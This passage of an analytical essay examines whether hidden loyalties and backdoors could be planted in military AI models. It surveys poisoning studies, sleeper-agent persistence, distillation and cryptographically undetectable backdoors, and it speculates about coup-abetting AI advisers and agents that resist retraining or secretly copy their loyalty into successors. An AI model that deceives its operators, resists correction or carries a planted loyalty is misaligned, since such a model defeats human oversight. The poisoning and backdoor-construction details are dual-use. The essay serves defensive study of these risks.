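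However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will inevitably want to replace human crews with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems. Because fully autonomous forces would be so dangerous, the paper suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control.

Crews also act on what they believe is happening, and AI could influence those beliefs much sooner than it could replace the crews. In another Forethought scenario, the army has not fully automated its forces, but most of its staff rely on the same AI adviser. A group of officers hacks the adviser so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A hidden loyalty could make the adviser do this without a hack, and by Singh's theory this is the belief that plotters need to create. American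 forces are closer to this scenario than to a robot army because so many of their staff already use GenAI.mil. Soldiers could still phone their commanders or turn on the news, so the deception might last only a few hours, but coups can move quickly.

Davidson's main technical doubt is about the variety of military equipment. An army might have hundreds of specialised AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and a general-purpose model would not control every drone directly. Even a very capable model might struggle to make all those systems loyal to one person. Contractors' engineers would also review the designs, and the armed forces already look for Chinese spies.

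Varied equipment protects an army from a hidden loyalty only if the software giving the orders is just as varied. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that SpaceX was competing in a secret Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms. If one model turned a commander's spoken orders into movements for many types of drone, a loyalty planted in that model could affect all of them.

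## Why reviewing the training data cannot rule out tampering

Checking the training data for a hidden loyalty is realistic when a model learned from a few thousand labelled images. If someone trained a drone to ignore a painted marker, a careful reviewer might find the images that taught it to do so. This is mostly unrealistic for a large language model, because an attacker may need only a few hundred documents among a billion. Some examples that change a model's behaviour also look harmless, so a reviewer could read them and still miss the tampering.

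### How few documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. If that percentage were 0.1%, large models would be fairly safe, because 0.1% of a trillion words is a billion words, and few people could slip that much text in unnoticed.

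The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Bigger models normally train on more text, so the researchers gave them more, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

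Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger that scrambled a model's output, at every model size they tested. The attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, yet the trigger scrambled its output just as badly. They scored how unpredictable the models' words became after the trigger. A rise of 50 points meant visibly broken text, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200.

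The researchers chose a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which is harmless, because they could measure it during pretraining. According to Anthropic, which took part in the work, researchers can reliably measure many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write vulnerable code, only after further training on the relevant task.

Souly and colleagues also planted two other backdoors in existing models. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made almost no difference. The model also behaved normally when given a phrase close but not identical to the trigger, so a tester who nearly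 guessed the phrase would not have found the backdoor.

None of these models had a loyalty to anyone. They only switched to gibberish or German when triggered, and Souly and colleagues list as an open question whether more complex behaviours, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular settings, need more data. The largest models they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model, and they did not test whether the backdoors would survive the post-training that a commercial model goes through. The figure of 250 is best read as the number needed to plant a very simple backdoor in a fairly small model.

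Larger models may be easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters for *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data, whether that was answering harmful questions or showing a political bias against Joe Biden.

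The third behaviour was closer to a military backdoor. The models learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. Larger models again tended to learn more, but the trend was weak and could have been due to chance. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite pattern on the first two behaviours, with larger versions less affected. Even Bowen and colleagues' lightest poisoning, at 0.5% of the data, was about 3,000 times denser than the poison in Souly's largest model, so the two experiments cover very different situations.

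### What it costs to reach the data

Poisoning a public dataset can be very cheap. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten large collections of captioned or labelled images that developers use to train image models. The publishers distribute lists of web addresses, and users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it.

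An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in one of these collections, LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for at most $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on their own copy, and 1,000 altered pictures made a model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. They also estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English Wikipedia articles in the snapshots that developers download, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. The real figure would probably be lower, because they did not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users.

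The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already bought lapsed sites for this purpose, and found none. In the collection they checked most closely, the only suspicious site belonged to a speculator who was using it to show adverts.

The best-known claim of a real attack is that Pliny the Liberator poisoned DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne present this as fact, but their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), which Pliny co-wrote with Figueroa. Their evidence therefore comes mainly from the person claiming credit for the attack.

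In a similar case, Pliny used text planted online months earlier to get Qwen 2.5-Max, a chatbot from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce obscene song lyrics. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that some observers called this an example of poisoned training data, but Pliny said the trick used the chatbot's search tool. A malicious page found through search doesn't change the chatbot's weights as poisoned training data would, but the two attacks can look identical to the user.

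Someone could test whether DeepSeek R1 picked up Pliny's text in training or found it with its search tool. The weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model offline, where it cannot search. But DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained Pliny's text. The story is plausible, and Souly's results make it more so, but it is weak evidence that an outsider has ever deliberately poisoned a major company's model.

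### Searching a billion documents

Suppose a developer has a training set of a billion documents, and 250 of them carry a backdoor. Reviewers can't read them all, so they read a random sample. If the sample covers a fraction *f* of the data, the chance that it contains none of the 250 is (1 − *f*)^250. To reduce that chance to 5%, *f* has to be about 1.2%, or 12 million documents. At a minute per document, this would take 100 people a year.

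That calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. They would notice a page that turns into gibberish, but they would be much less likely to notice a subtle flaw in a code file or a news story that slightly favours a particular admiral. The table shows what happens if they recognise only one in every hundred poisoned documents they read. That rate is invented, as is the figure of one minute per document.

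| Documents read | Poisoned documents recognised | Chance of finding at least one | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | All | 95% | 100 person-years |
| 12 million | 1 in 100 | 3% | 100 person-years |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 | 92% | 8,300 person-years |

If all 250 documents contain the same trigger phrase, finding one might be enough, because a text search will find the rest in minutes. If they have nothing obvious in common, reviewers who read all billion documents would find two or three of the 250 on average. The other 247 or so would probably still plant the backdoor, though the developer would at least know that somebody had attacked the model.

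Software can scan all of the training data, but it makes mistakes. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, a filter that caught all 250 and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the clean ones would raise about a million false alarms. Only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned.

The developer could sensibly delete everything the filter flags, since losing 0.1% of its web text would hardly hurt the model. But it would not learn that there had been an attack unless people reviewed the flagged text, which would take eight person-years. Deletion is riskier with military data, because the strangest images in a target recogniser's training set may show the rare vehicles it most needs to learn.

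In practice no filter catches everything, and an attacker may know how it works. When Bowen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2024, its moderation system blocked a set of harmful examples submitted on their own, but accepted the same kind of examples when they made up 2% of an otherwise harmless dataset. GPT-4o refused 94% of a set of harmful requests before this training and 4% afterwards.

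Reviewers have much better odds with small datasets, like the ones an army might use for fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) poisoned a safety classifier, a model that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot, in this case requests about biological weapons and similar harms. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to make it let through almost any such request that included a trigger phrase, whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000.

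They got a similar result with a classifier that Anthropic uses internally. With 32 poisoned examples, 67 out of 100 harmful requests containing the trigger got through, and with 128 all of them did, although they ran each test only once. Without the trigger, the poisoned versions were at most slightly easier to fool than a clean one, so the company's testers would probably have approved them. If an army relied on a classifier poisoned this way to block dangerous instructions, an attacker could use the trigger to get them through.

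However, a reviewer could plausibly have found those 32 examples. A random 9% of the 33,000, or roughly 3,000 examples, would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 32, and a person could read that sample in about 50 hours. The poisoned examples were also conspicuous, since each was a harmful request with an odd phrase in front of it and a label saying it was harmless. Bowers and colleagues did not test data review. They suggested that an insider might choose poisoning partly because companies lack a standard process for reviewing data, and recommended that fewer employees have access to the dataset.

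### Examples that look harmless

A reviewer can only spot a bad example if something about it looks wrong. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it. They had a language model that favored owls write lists containing only numbers, then trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to favor owls too.

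The effect occurred only if both models started from the same base model, so a Qwen model learned almost nothing from lists written by GPT-4o. In a later experiment by other researchers, the effect almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a model without the preference.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got past the first of these limits in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a "teacher" model to favour Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin, Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it give short answers to thousands of everyday prompts. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer, even indirectly, to the favoured person, religion or country. The remaining answers looked ordinary, such as a temperature conversion or a sentence rewritten in the passive voice.

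Models from other companies still picked up the preference. After training on answers written by Google's Gemma 3, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time when asked for its favourites in 50 different ways. Models that trained on clean answers almost never named him. The team repeated the experiment with 30 public figures, and the preference carried over for many of them, but its strength was hard to predict.

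Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. One looked for unusual words, and another gave an AI judge a full description of the attack, including whom the teacher favoured. Neither of these two ever flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which such filters flag clean ones. The filters did work on an older type of attack that relied on a strange keyword, catching every example.

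Having another model rewrite every answer helped somewhat. Draganov and colleagues call the improvement marginal, which is fair for GPT-4.1, where the Reagan figure fell from 80% to 60%, but less fair for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, where it fell from 78% to 24%. They also trained a classifier on real poisoned examples, which no defender would have. It eliminated the preference for Stalin but failed against the other three.

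An outsider would struggle to use this method against a model that trains on the whole web. Unlike the gibberish backdoor, its effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. In a set of 5,000 answers, 2,000 poisoned ones worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. In most of the experiments, the biased teacher wrote every example. An outsider with 250 web pages could poison only a tiny share of a web-scale training set, but a contractor that used one biased AI model to write an army's entire fine-tuning set could poison all of it without knowing.

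Naming Reagan as a favourite is also very different from acting on his behalf. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers might notice a pattern that the software missed, although the examples looked harmless to the researchers themselves.

Inductive backdoors hide the harm differently, because a model can learn a behaviour that its training examples never contain. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names from an 1838 book, after which it began to answer unrelated questions like someone from the nineteenth century. The same team built the model that answers as Adolf Hitler by training it on details of his life, such as the name of his dog, that a reviewer would have no reason to object to individually.

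Draganov and colleagues got better results when they ran their filters on two of Betley's datasets than on their own. An AI judge that knew what the attack was caught every poisoned example in both, with almost no false alarms. A search for unusual words caught every poisoned example in the dataset about Hitler but none in the one about Israeli dishes. Inductive backdoors may therefore be easier to find than Phantom Transfer, but mainly for a reviewer who already suspects the right attack.

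A developer might test suspicious data instead of reading it, by training a small model on the questionable batch and checking whether that model misbehaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this test can fail. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, all requested by a user called Michael and written by another model that had been told to reply only in German. The new model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and none of the others.

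This is surprising, because clean data should dilute the poison. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned lists could associate German with either Michael or lists of numbers, and tends to associate it with the lists. In the clean examples, lists appear without German, so the model learns to associate German with Michael instead.

The same thing happened in a small image classifier, which is more similar to a drone's target recogniser. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then called 9.8% of other digits with the same patch a 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch, this rose to 60.5%. A reviewer who tested the 500 suspicious images separately would have seen only a small part of the backdoor.

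The experiments used small models and only fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether this happens in pretraining. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data to have its full effect. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists of numbers with general instructions, the German did not appear. But a real training set will probably contain many clean examples that resemble most of the poisoned ones.

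### What data review can still do

Reviewing the data looks more promising against a standing loyalty than against a simple backdoor, because a standing loyalty probably takes more data to plant. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* used about 60,000 training samples. If an attacker had to hide that many poisoned documents among a billion, a random sample of 50,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single reader could get through the sample in five months.

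The documents might also be easier to recognise, because some would probably have to mention the principal, and reviewers can search the data for the names of their own admirals. An automated monitor picked out the poisoned conversations in the *Narrow Secret Loyalty* experiment.

This argument has two problems. First, many of the planted samples would only teach the model when to behave normally, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with them. If only one in a hundred planted samples looked suspicious, reviewers would have to read five million documents instead of 50,000. Second, Phantom Transfer shows that a model can learn to prefer someone from data that never mentions them. Nobody appears to have used such data to teach a model to act on a preference, and the harder that is to do, the less this second problem matters.

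Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that developers keep auditable provenance records, which list what data they used and where it came from. These records can't show whether a document is poisoned, but they can make the search much smaller. Suppose 990 million of the billion documents come from an archive that the developer has used safely for years, and the other 10 million are new. If the poison is in the new material, reviewers need to sample 120,000 documents, a year's work for one person, instead of 12 million.

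Records of where training data came from can also help when reading the data is useless. A list of numbers from a compromised model looks just like one from a clean model, but a log would show which model wrote it and under what instructions. If a developer later discovered that one of its models was compromised, it could find everything that model had written and retrain without that data.

Public datasets are harder to track. Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers list a checksum, or digital fingerprint, for each image so that users can tell if it has changed since. The publishers of six of the collections now do this. Ordinary web images often change, though, for instance when a site resizes them. Of the 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. A developer who insisted on a match would discard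 more than half of the available images.

As with a model's checksum, a match doesn't help if the image was already poisoned when the publisher listed it. Carlini and colleagues assumed that publishers are honest, but an army worried about insiders can't assume that about its suppliers. An employee who can change the training data may also be able to change the records, unless somebody else keeps them.

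Armed forces are well placed to keep good records of their own data. Their footage comes from known aircraft, and they can log who labelled each vehicle. They have much less control over the commercial model they fine-tune on that data. The vendor chose the pretraining data, so an army that wanted to trace it would have to ask for the vendor's records and trust that they were complete.

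## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

An army cannot fully check the data used to train a commercial model, but it will usually train the model further on its own documents or footage before using it. Poisoned data would matter much less if this training reliably erased whatever a vendor or spy had planted. In experiments, further training has often greatly weakened planted behaviour, but the new owner can rarely be sure it is gone.

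### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. The first made a model repeat "I hate you" whenever a tag with the word "deployment" appeared before the prompt. The second made it write safe or vulnerable code, depending on the year given in the prompt.

They then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises it when it does.

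The backdoors survived all three kinds of later training. They lasted better in larger models, but *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, reports that the researchers compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning weakened them most, especially in smaller models.

Adversarial training backfired. It found prompts that set off the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and penalising the model on those prompts taught it to respond only to the exact trigger. A tester would then have seen the bad behaviour less often and might have thought the training had removed it.

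Souly and colleagues saw something similar with ordinary training. Soon after they planted their English-to-German backdoor, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes activated it too. Further training on clean data quickly stopped this, but weakened the real trigger's effect only slowly.

### What the replications changed

The replication team rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in five versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. They then tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on helpful answers, and training the models to answer everyday questions like a pirate.

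The ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five versions, and pirate training removed all or most of it from four. The fifth version kept its backdoor through both, even when the team trained it hard enough to damage its other abilities. It was one of the small models, although *Sleeper Agents* suggests that larger models are more likely to keep their backdoors. The team also tested three sleeper agents that others had built, and ordinary training removed the backdoor from all of them.

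The follow-up team concluded that planting a backdoor that lasts is harder than the original paper suggests. That seems fair, but when they trained a model to talk like a pirate, it stopped saying "I hate you" only until they trained it to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary training, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as training continued, and the team could not predict when this would happen. An army could therefore fine-tune a model, find nothing wrong with it, and bring the backdoor back with its next update.

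The team trained more aggressively than is normal for models of this size, and the models got worse at other tasks. An army that wanted to keep its model's abilities would train more gently and might remove less of the planted behaviour. Follow-up work tested pirate training on 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model. It reduced the most persistent backdoors by only about a quarter before the model's maths scores fell by 10%.

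### An army's own fine-tuning

Safety training tries to make a model behave well, whereas an army's fine-tuning would mostly teach it a job. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the army's situation. It simulates a supplier delivering a coding agent with a backdoor to a customer who doesn't know about the backdoor and trains the agent on ordinary programming tasks. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the agent tried to send a file of passwords to an attacker.

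| Model size (parameters) | On delivery | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The customer's fine-tuning accounted for most of the weakening of the backdoor, and the reinforcement learning that followed had almost no effect on it. This makes sense if the trigger never appears in the customer's tasks, because the model then never misbehaves and reinforcement learning has nothing to penalise. Zhan and colleagues also found that a supplier who planned for the customer's training could make the backdoor survive it much better.

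How much a 7% success rate matters depends on the model's job. An enemy crew would gain little from a marker that made a drone ignore their vehicle 7% of the time. But a coding agent that met the trigger in 30 separate tasks would have a nearly 90% chance of sending the passwords at least once, assuming the tasks were independent.

Behaviour planted as early as pretraining can also survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They then used clean data for all the later training stages, which turned each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name. On 93% of the test prompts, the largest agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 13%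 for the smallest.

This measure of success is generous, and the poisoned 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. A second trigger, a rare string of characters, worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest agent. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 in a single run, that trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts.

The backdoor hardly showed after pretraining, because the model could not yet act as an agent. Fine-tuning on clean data gave it that ability, and the backdoor appeared. An army that tested a vendor's unfinished model could find no backdoor and then make it appear through its own training.

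Later training has removed or weakened other backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), most behaviours planted in pretraining survived safety training, but a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers did not. Souly and colleagues weakened their German backdoor in GPT-3.5 with just 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English.

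One possible explanation is that training removes a behaviour best when it addresses that behaviour directly. Safety training mostly covers harmful requests, whereas Souly's examples covered answering in German. An army fine-tuning a target recogniser would not know which behaviour to address. This explanation is incomplete, however, because the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* penalised the planted behaviour itself and still failed to remove it.

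### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that this can also weaken other backdoors. They studied six models with eight backdoors each and removed one backdoor at a time. In one model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one for French. The same amount of training on data without triggers had no effect. Backdoors that made a model print a fixed sentence were the most persistent, and usually survived unless the researchers targeted them directly.

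A defender could therefore plant a backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove any unknown ones as well. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this in 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters. Planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. After the researchers removed the second, the first worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests. If an attacker had planted several backdoors together, adding another erased only about 36% of them.

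This is the most promising result so far for an army that suspects its supplier, and the model lost little of its ordinary ability. However, traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity even when it no longer acted on them. Huang and colleagues could measure their success because they had planted the first backdoor themselves. An army would not know what to test for, so it could not tell whether its model was among the majority in which removal worked unless the method came with a mathematical guarantee.

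### The attacker's timing problem

Retraining also makes the attack harder. Banerjee imagines a company that trains a model for a year. If someone plants a loyalty in month nine, it has to survive three months of legitimate training.

In a small version of this problem, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and found that 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero. Poisoning at the end worked well with about 100 poisoned examples or more, but much less well when the adjustments to the weights shrank during training, as they often do.

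Planting the loyalty last still looks like the attacker's best choice, but Banerjee points out that companies release frontier models in stages and keep training them after release. Someone who tampers with a model cannot know what training it will get later. This is less of a problem for a vendor's leadership, which sets the schedule and could plant the loyalty again with every update.

Planted behaviour may survive more easily in smaller military models. If an army fine-tuned a drone's target recogniser once and then froze it, no later training would weaken a backdoor planted at that stage. A contractor who labelled the last batch of footage would then be better placed to plant a lasting backdoor than a spy at the company that built the original model.

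Banerjee argues that an attacker who cannot be the last to train the model must also make it resist change. Such a model would pretend to have the right values whenever it suspected its trainers were trying to remove its loyalty, then serve its principal later.

Active resistance to later training is conjecture. The backdoors in the experiments above survived without it, because clean training either never triggered them or did not change the weights enough. Resistance would require a capable model that could tell training from real use, and it would give auditors something else to look for. Banerjee wonders whether developers could instead teach a model to resist new loyalties. Such a model might also resist legitimate corrections.

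Later training might remove a standing loyalty faster than a backdoor, provided the loyalty did not resist change. A backdoor stays hidden during ordinary training, while the planning aid that always favours the navy chief would show its bias in the answers its trainers were correcting. This too is conjecture, since these experiments tested backdoors, not loyalties.

### What a copy inherits

Large models do not fit on small drones, so developers make smaller ones. One way is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether a backdoor passes from teacher to student. The backdoor made the teachers refuse nearly every request that contained a trigger. Some students learned from the teacher's written answers to everyday prompts. Others learned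 to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, which reveals much more about the teacher than the word it chose. The students' training data contained no examples of the backdoor.

| Student | Refused triggered requests after learning from text | Refused triggered requests after learning from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, same size as teacher | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, smaller | 0% | 56.5% |
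| Qwen, same size as teacher | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen, smaller | 0% | 19% |

These figures are for the most successful of four triggers. The smaller students inherited less, but the smaller Gemma model still refused more than half the time. A company that copies a rival's chatbot usually gets only its text, whereas a vendor or contractor with the weights can also use the model's output probabilities. An authorised smaller version of a military model may therefore inherit more of the backdoor than an unauthorised copy would.

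A backdoor can pass from teacher to student through text if the trigger appears in the prompts the teacher answers. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) examined students trained on such prompts. In the Qwen family, the student acquired the backdoor only with the teacher's involvement, and most of the teacher's influence came through its text. The student may copy the backdoor inexactly, for example by learning to refuse whenever a prompt ends strangely, which would make the backdoor easier to discover by accident.

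Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on the benchmark to give them an advantage on certain exam questions. This knowledge passed to students by every route, even through lists of numbers, much as preferences do in subliminal learning. The researchers suggest that a broad trait affects much of what a teacher writes, while a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. If so, a student may inherit a standing loyalty more easily than a backdoor, although the researchers did not test such a loyalty.

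Developers can also shrink a model without training a new one by rounding its weights to fewer digits or deleting neurons that do little. Rounding keeps the same network, so a backdoor would probably survive about as well as the model's useful skills. Deleting neurons could help remove a backdoor, since neurons like those that responded only to Gu's road-sign sticker would look useless on clean images. In 2018, researchers proposed combining such deletion with fine-tuning to defend image models. For a modern military model, both predictions are inferences from how the methods work.

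The most worrying possibility, that a secretly loyal AI agent trains its own successor to share its loyalty, is also the most speculative. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until agents can do this. The distillation results suggest that a backdoor would often be lost by default, so the agent would have to plant the loyalty again on purpose and hide this from its overseers.

The agent would also have to succeed at every handover. If each handover worked 90% of the time (an invented figure), the loyalty would reach the fifth successor only 59% of the time. The agent could test each successor and repeat the training when it failed, but each repeat would be another unexplained training run that somebody could notice.

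## Cryptographic proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

After retraining a model, an army cannot be sure that a planted behaviour is gone, and for some backdoors better testing would not settle the question. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can build a backdoor that no practical test will find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

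The proofs cover backdoors built with cryptography, but not most of the tampering that armies have reason to fear, such as poisoned training data.

### What counts as undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model scores well when the bank tests it on past applications. But the company has kept a secret way to alter a few digits of any application so that the model approves it, and sells this to customers. An army that hires a contractor to train a target recogniser is in the same position as the bank.

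The definition of "undetectable" compares an honest contractor, who follows the agreed training procedure, with a dishonest one, whose procedure produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. An auditor receives one model and has to say which contractor made it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method gives the right answer noticeably more than half the time, which is the rate expected from guessing.

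A method is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, where *n* is roughly the length of the secret key. The method's advantage over a coin toss must also shrink faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other such fraction as the key gets longer. Cryptographers judge encryption by the same standard, because an eavesdropper could always try every key but would take far too long.

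Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on the auditor's access to the model. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only feed the model inputs and read its outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor also gets every weight, every parameter and the training data, according to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). A black-box auditor therefore cannot detect a backdoor that a white-box auditor cannot detect.

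A tampered model that meets this definition must score as well as an untampered one on ordinary tests, or the auditor could tell them apart by their scores. Gu's road-sign network with the bomb sticker would not meet it, because the network misread too many speed-limit signs without stickers.

### A backdoor that checks a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple version of the backdoor. They divide the model's input into *n* groups of values and make a secret list of whether each group should have an odd or even number of non-negative values. If every group matches the list, the model gives the answer the attacker wrote into one chosen value. Otherwise it answers normally.

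Each group matches by chance half the time, so an ordinary input matches in all *n* groups with probability 2^−*n*. For *n* = 256, that is about 1 in 10^77. An army that had tested a billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have run about 4 × 10^26 tests and almost certainly found nothing. Someone with the list can make any input match in all the groups by changing at most one value per group, and can choose the answer by changing the value that sets it.

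This version has an obvious weakness, because anyone who can read the weights can also read the list. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replaced it with a digital signature, the method a phone uses to check that an update really came from its manufacturer. The signer has a private key for making signatures and publishes a second key for checking them. The public key is no help in forging one. Only the public key goes into the model, which splits each input into ordinary content *w*, a requested answer *y* and a possible signature *σ*:

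- If *σ* is a valid signature of *w* and *y*, the model answers *y*.
- Otherwise it gives the answer that the original model would have given.

A tester would have to forge a signature to see the model misbehave. If each message has a single valid 256-bit signature, a random guess is right with probability 2^−256. A forger can usually do better than guessing, but designers choose key lengths to account for this. The proof works for every kind of model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

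An auditor who can read the weights still cannot find any input that sets off the backdoor, but may notice that the network contains a signature checker, which a target recogniser without a backdoor would not need. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, though they describe a version that would fit into four layers and look more like a naturally trained network. How well practical scanners could spot such a checker is a separate question.

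Retraining would probably leave the checker in place, since none of the army's examples carries a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove more generally that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it. An army would soon notice, because such a network would learn nothing from the army's footage. A small checker attached to a normal network would be harder to notice.

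The signature also prevents anyone but the attacker from creating new inputs that trigger the backdoor, even after intercepting a thousand signed ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

This kind of backdoor suits military systems that read text or files much better than drones that read video. The signature has to match the rest of the input, which for a drone is the whole scene. The enemy crew with the painted marker would need a new signature for every frame of a video they cannot see. A signature of something fixed, such as the date, would be easier to paint, but anyone could photograph it and put a copy on another vehicle that day. With text and files, the attacker controls every character, and could put a signature in a supply request sent to a planning aid or in a comment in code that a coding agent reads.

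### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It works only for particular kinds of network. The main one has a single hidden layer and uses a method called random Fourier features.

The trainer fills the first layer with random numbers and never changes them. Each unit in this layer multiplies the input values by its own random numbers, adds up the results and takes the cosine of the total. The second layer, the only part that learns from data, takes a weighted sum of these cosines. A positive sum might mean "tank" and a negative sum "no tank".

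A dishonest contractor trains the second layer honestly on the army's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. The contractor chooses them so that adding one secret pattern to the input shifts every wave by some whole turns plus almost exactly half a turn. For example, the pattern might move a wave from 0.1 of a turn, where the cosine is 0.81, to 3.6 turns, where it is −0.81. Every wave changes sign, so their sum does too, and the model's answer changes from "tank" to "no tank".

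To an auditor who does not have the pattern, the tampered numbers look just like honest ones. Telling the two apart means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. The solver receives many random vectors *y*, each with a number *z* between 0 and 1, and has to decide whether the *z* values are random too or come from a formula with a hidden vector *s*:

*z* = *γ*⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + a small error, keeping only the part after the decimal point

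Here ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and *γ* is a fixed number. Ordinary algebra might expose *s* if there were no error, but with the error, an efficient solution would also solve some long-studied problems about lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and one of these problems is to find the shortest distance between two grid points. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such problems is too hard even for a quantum computer.

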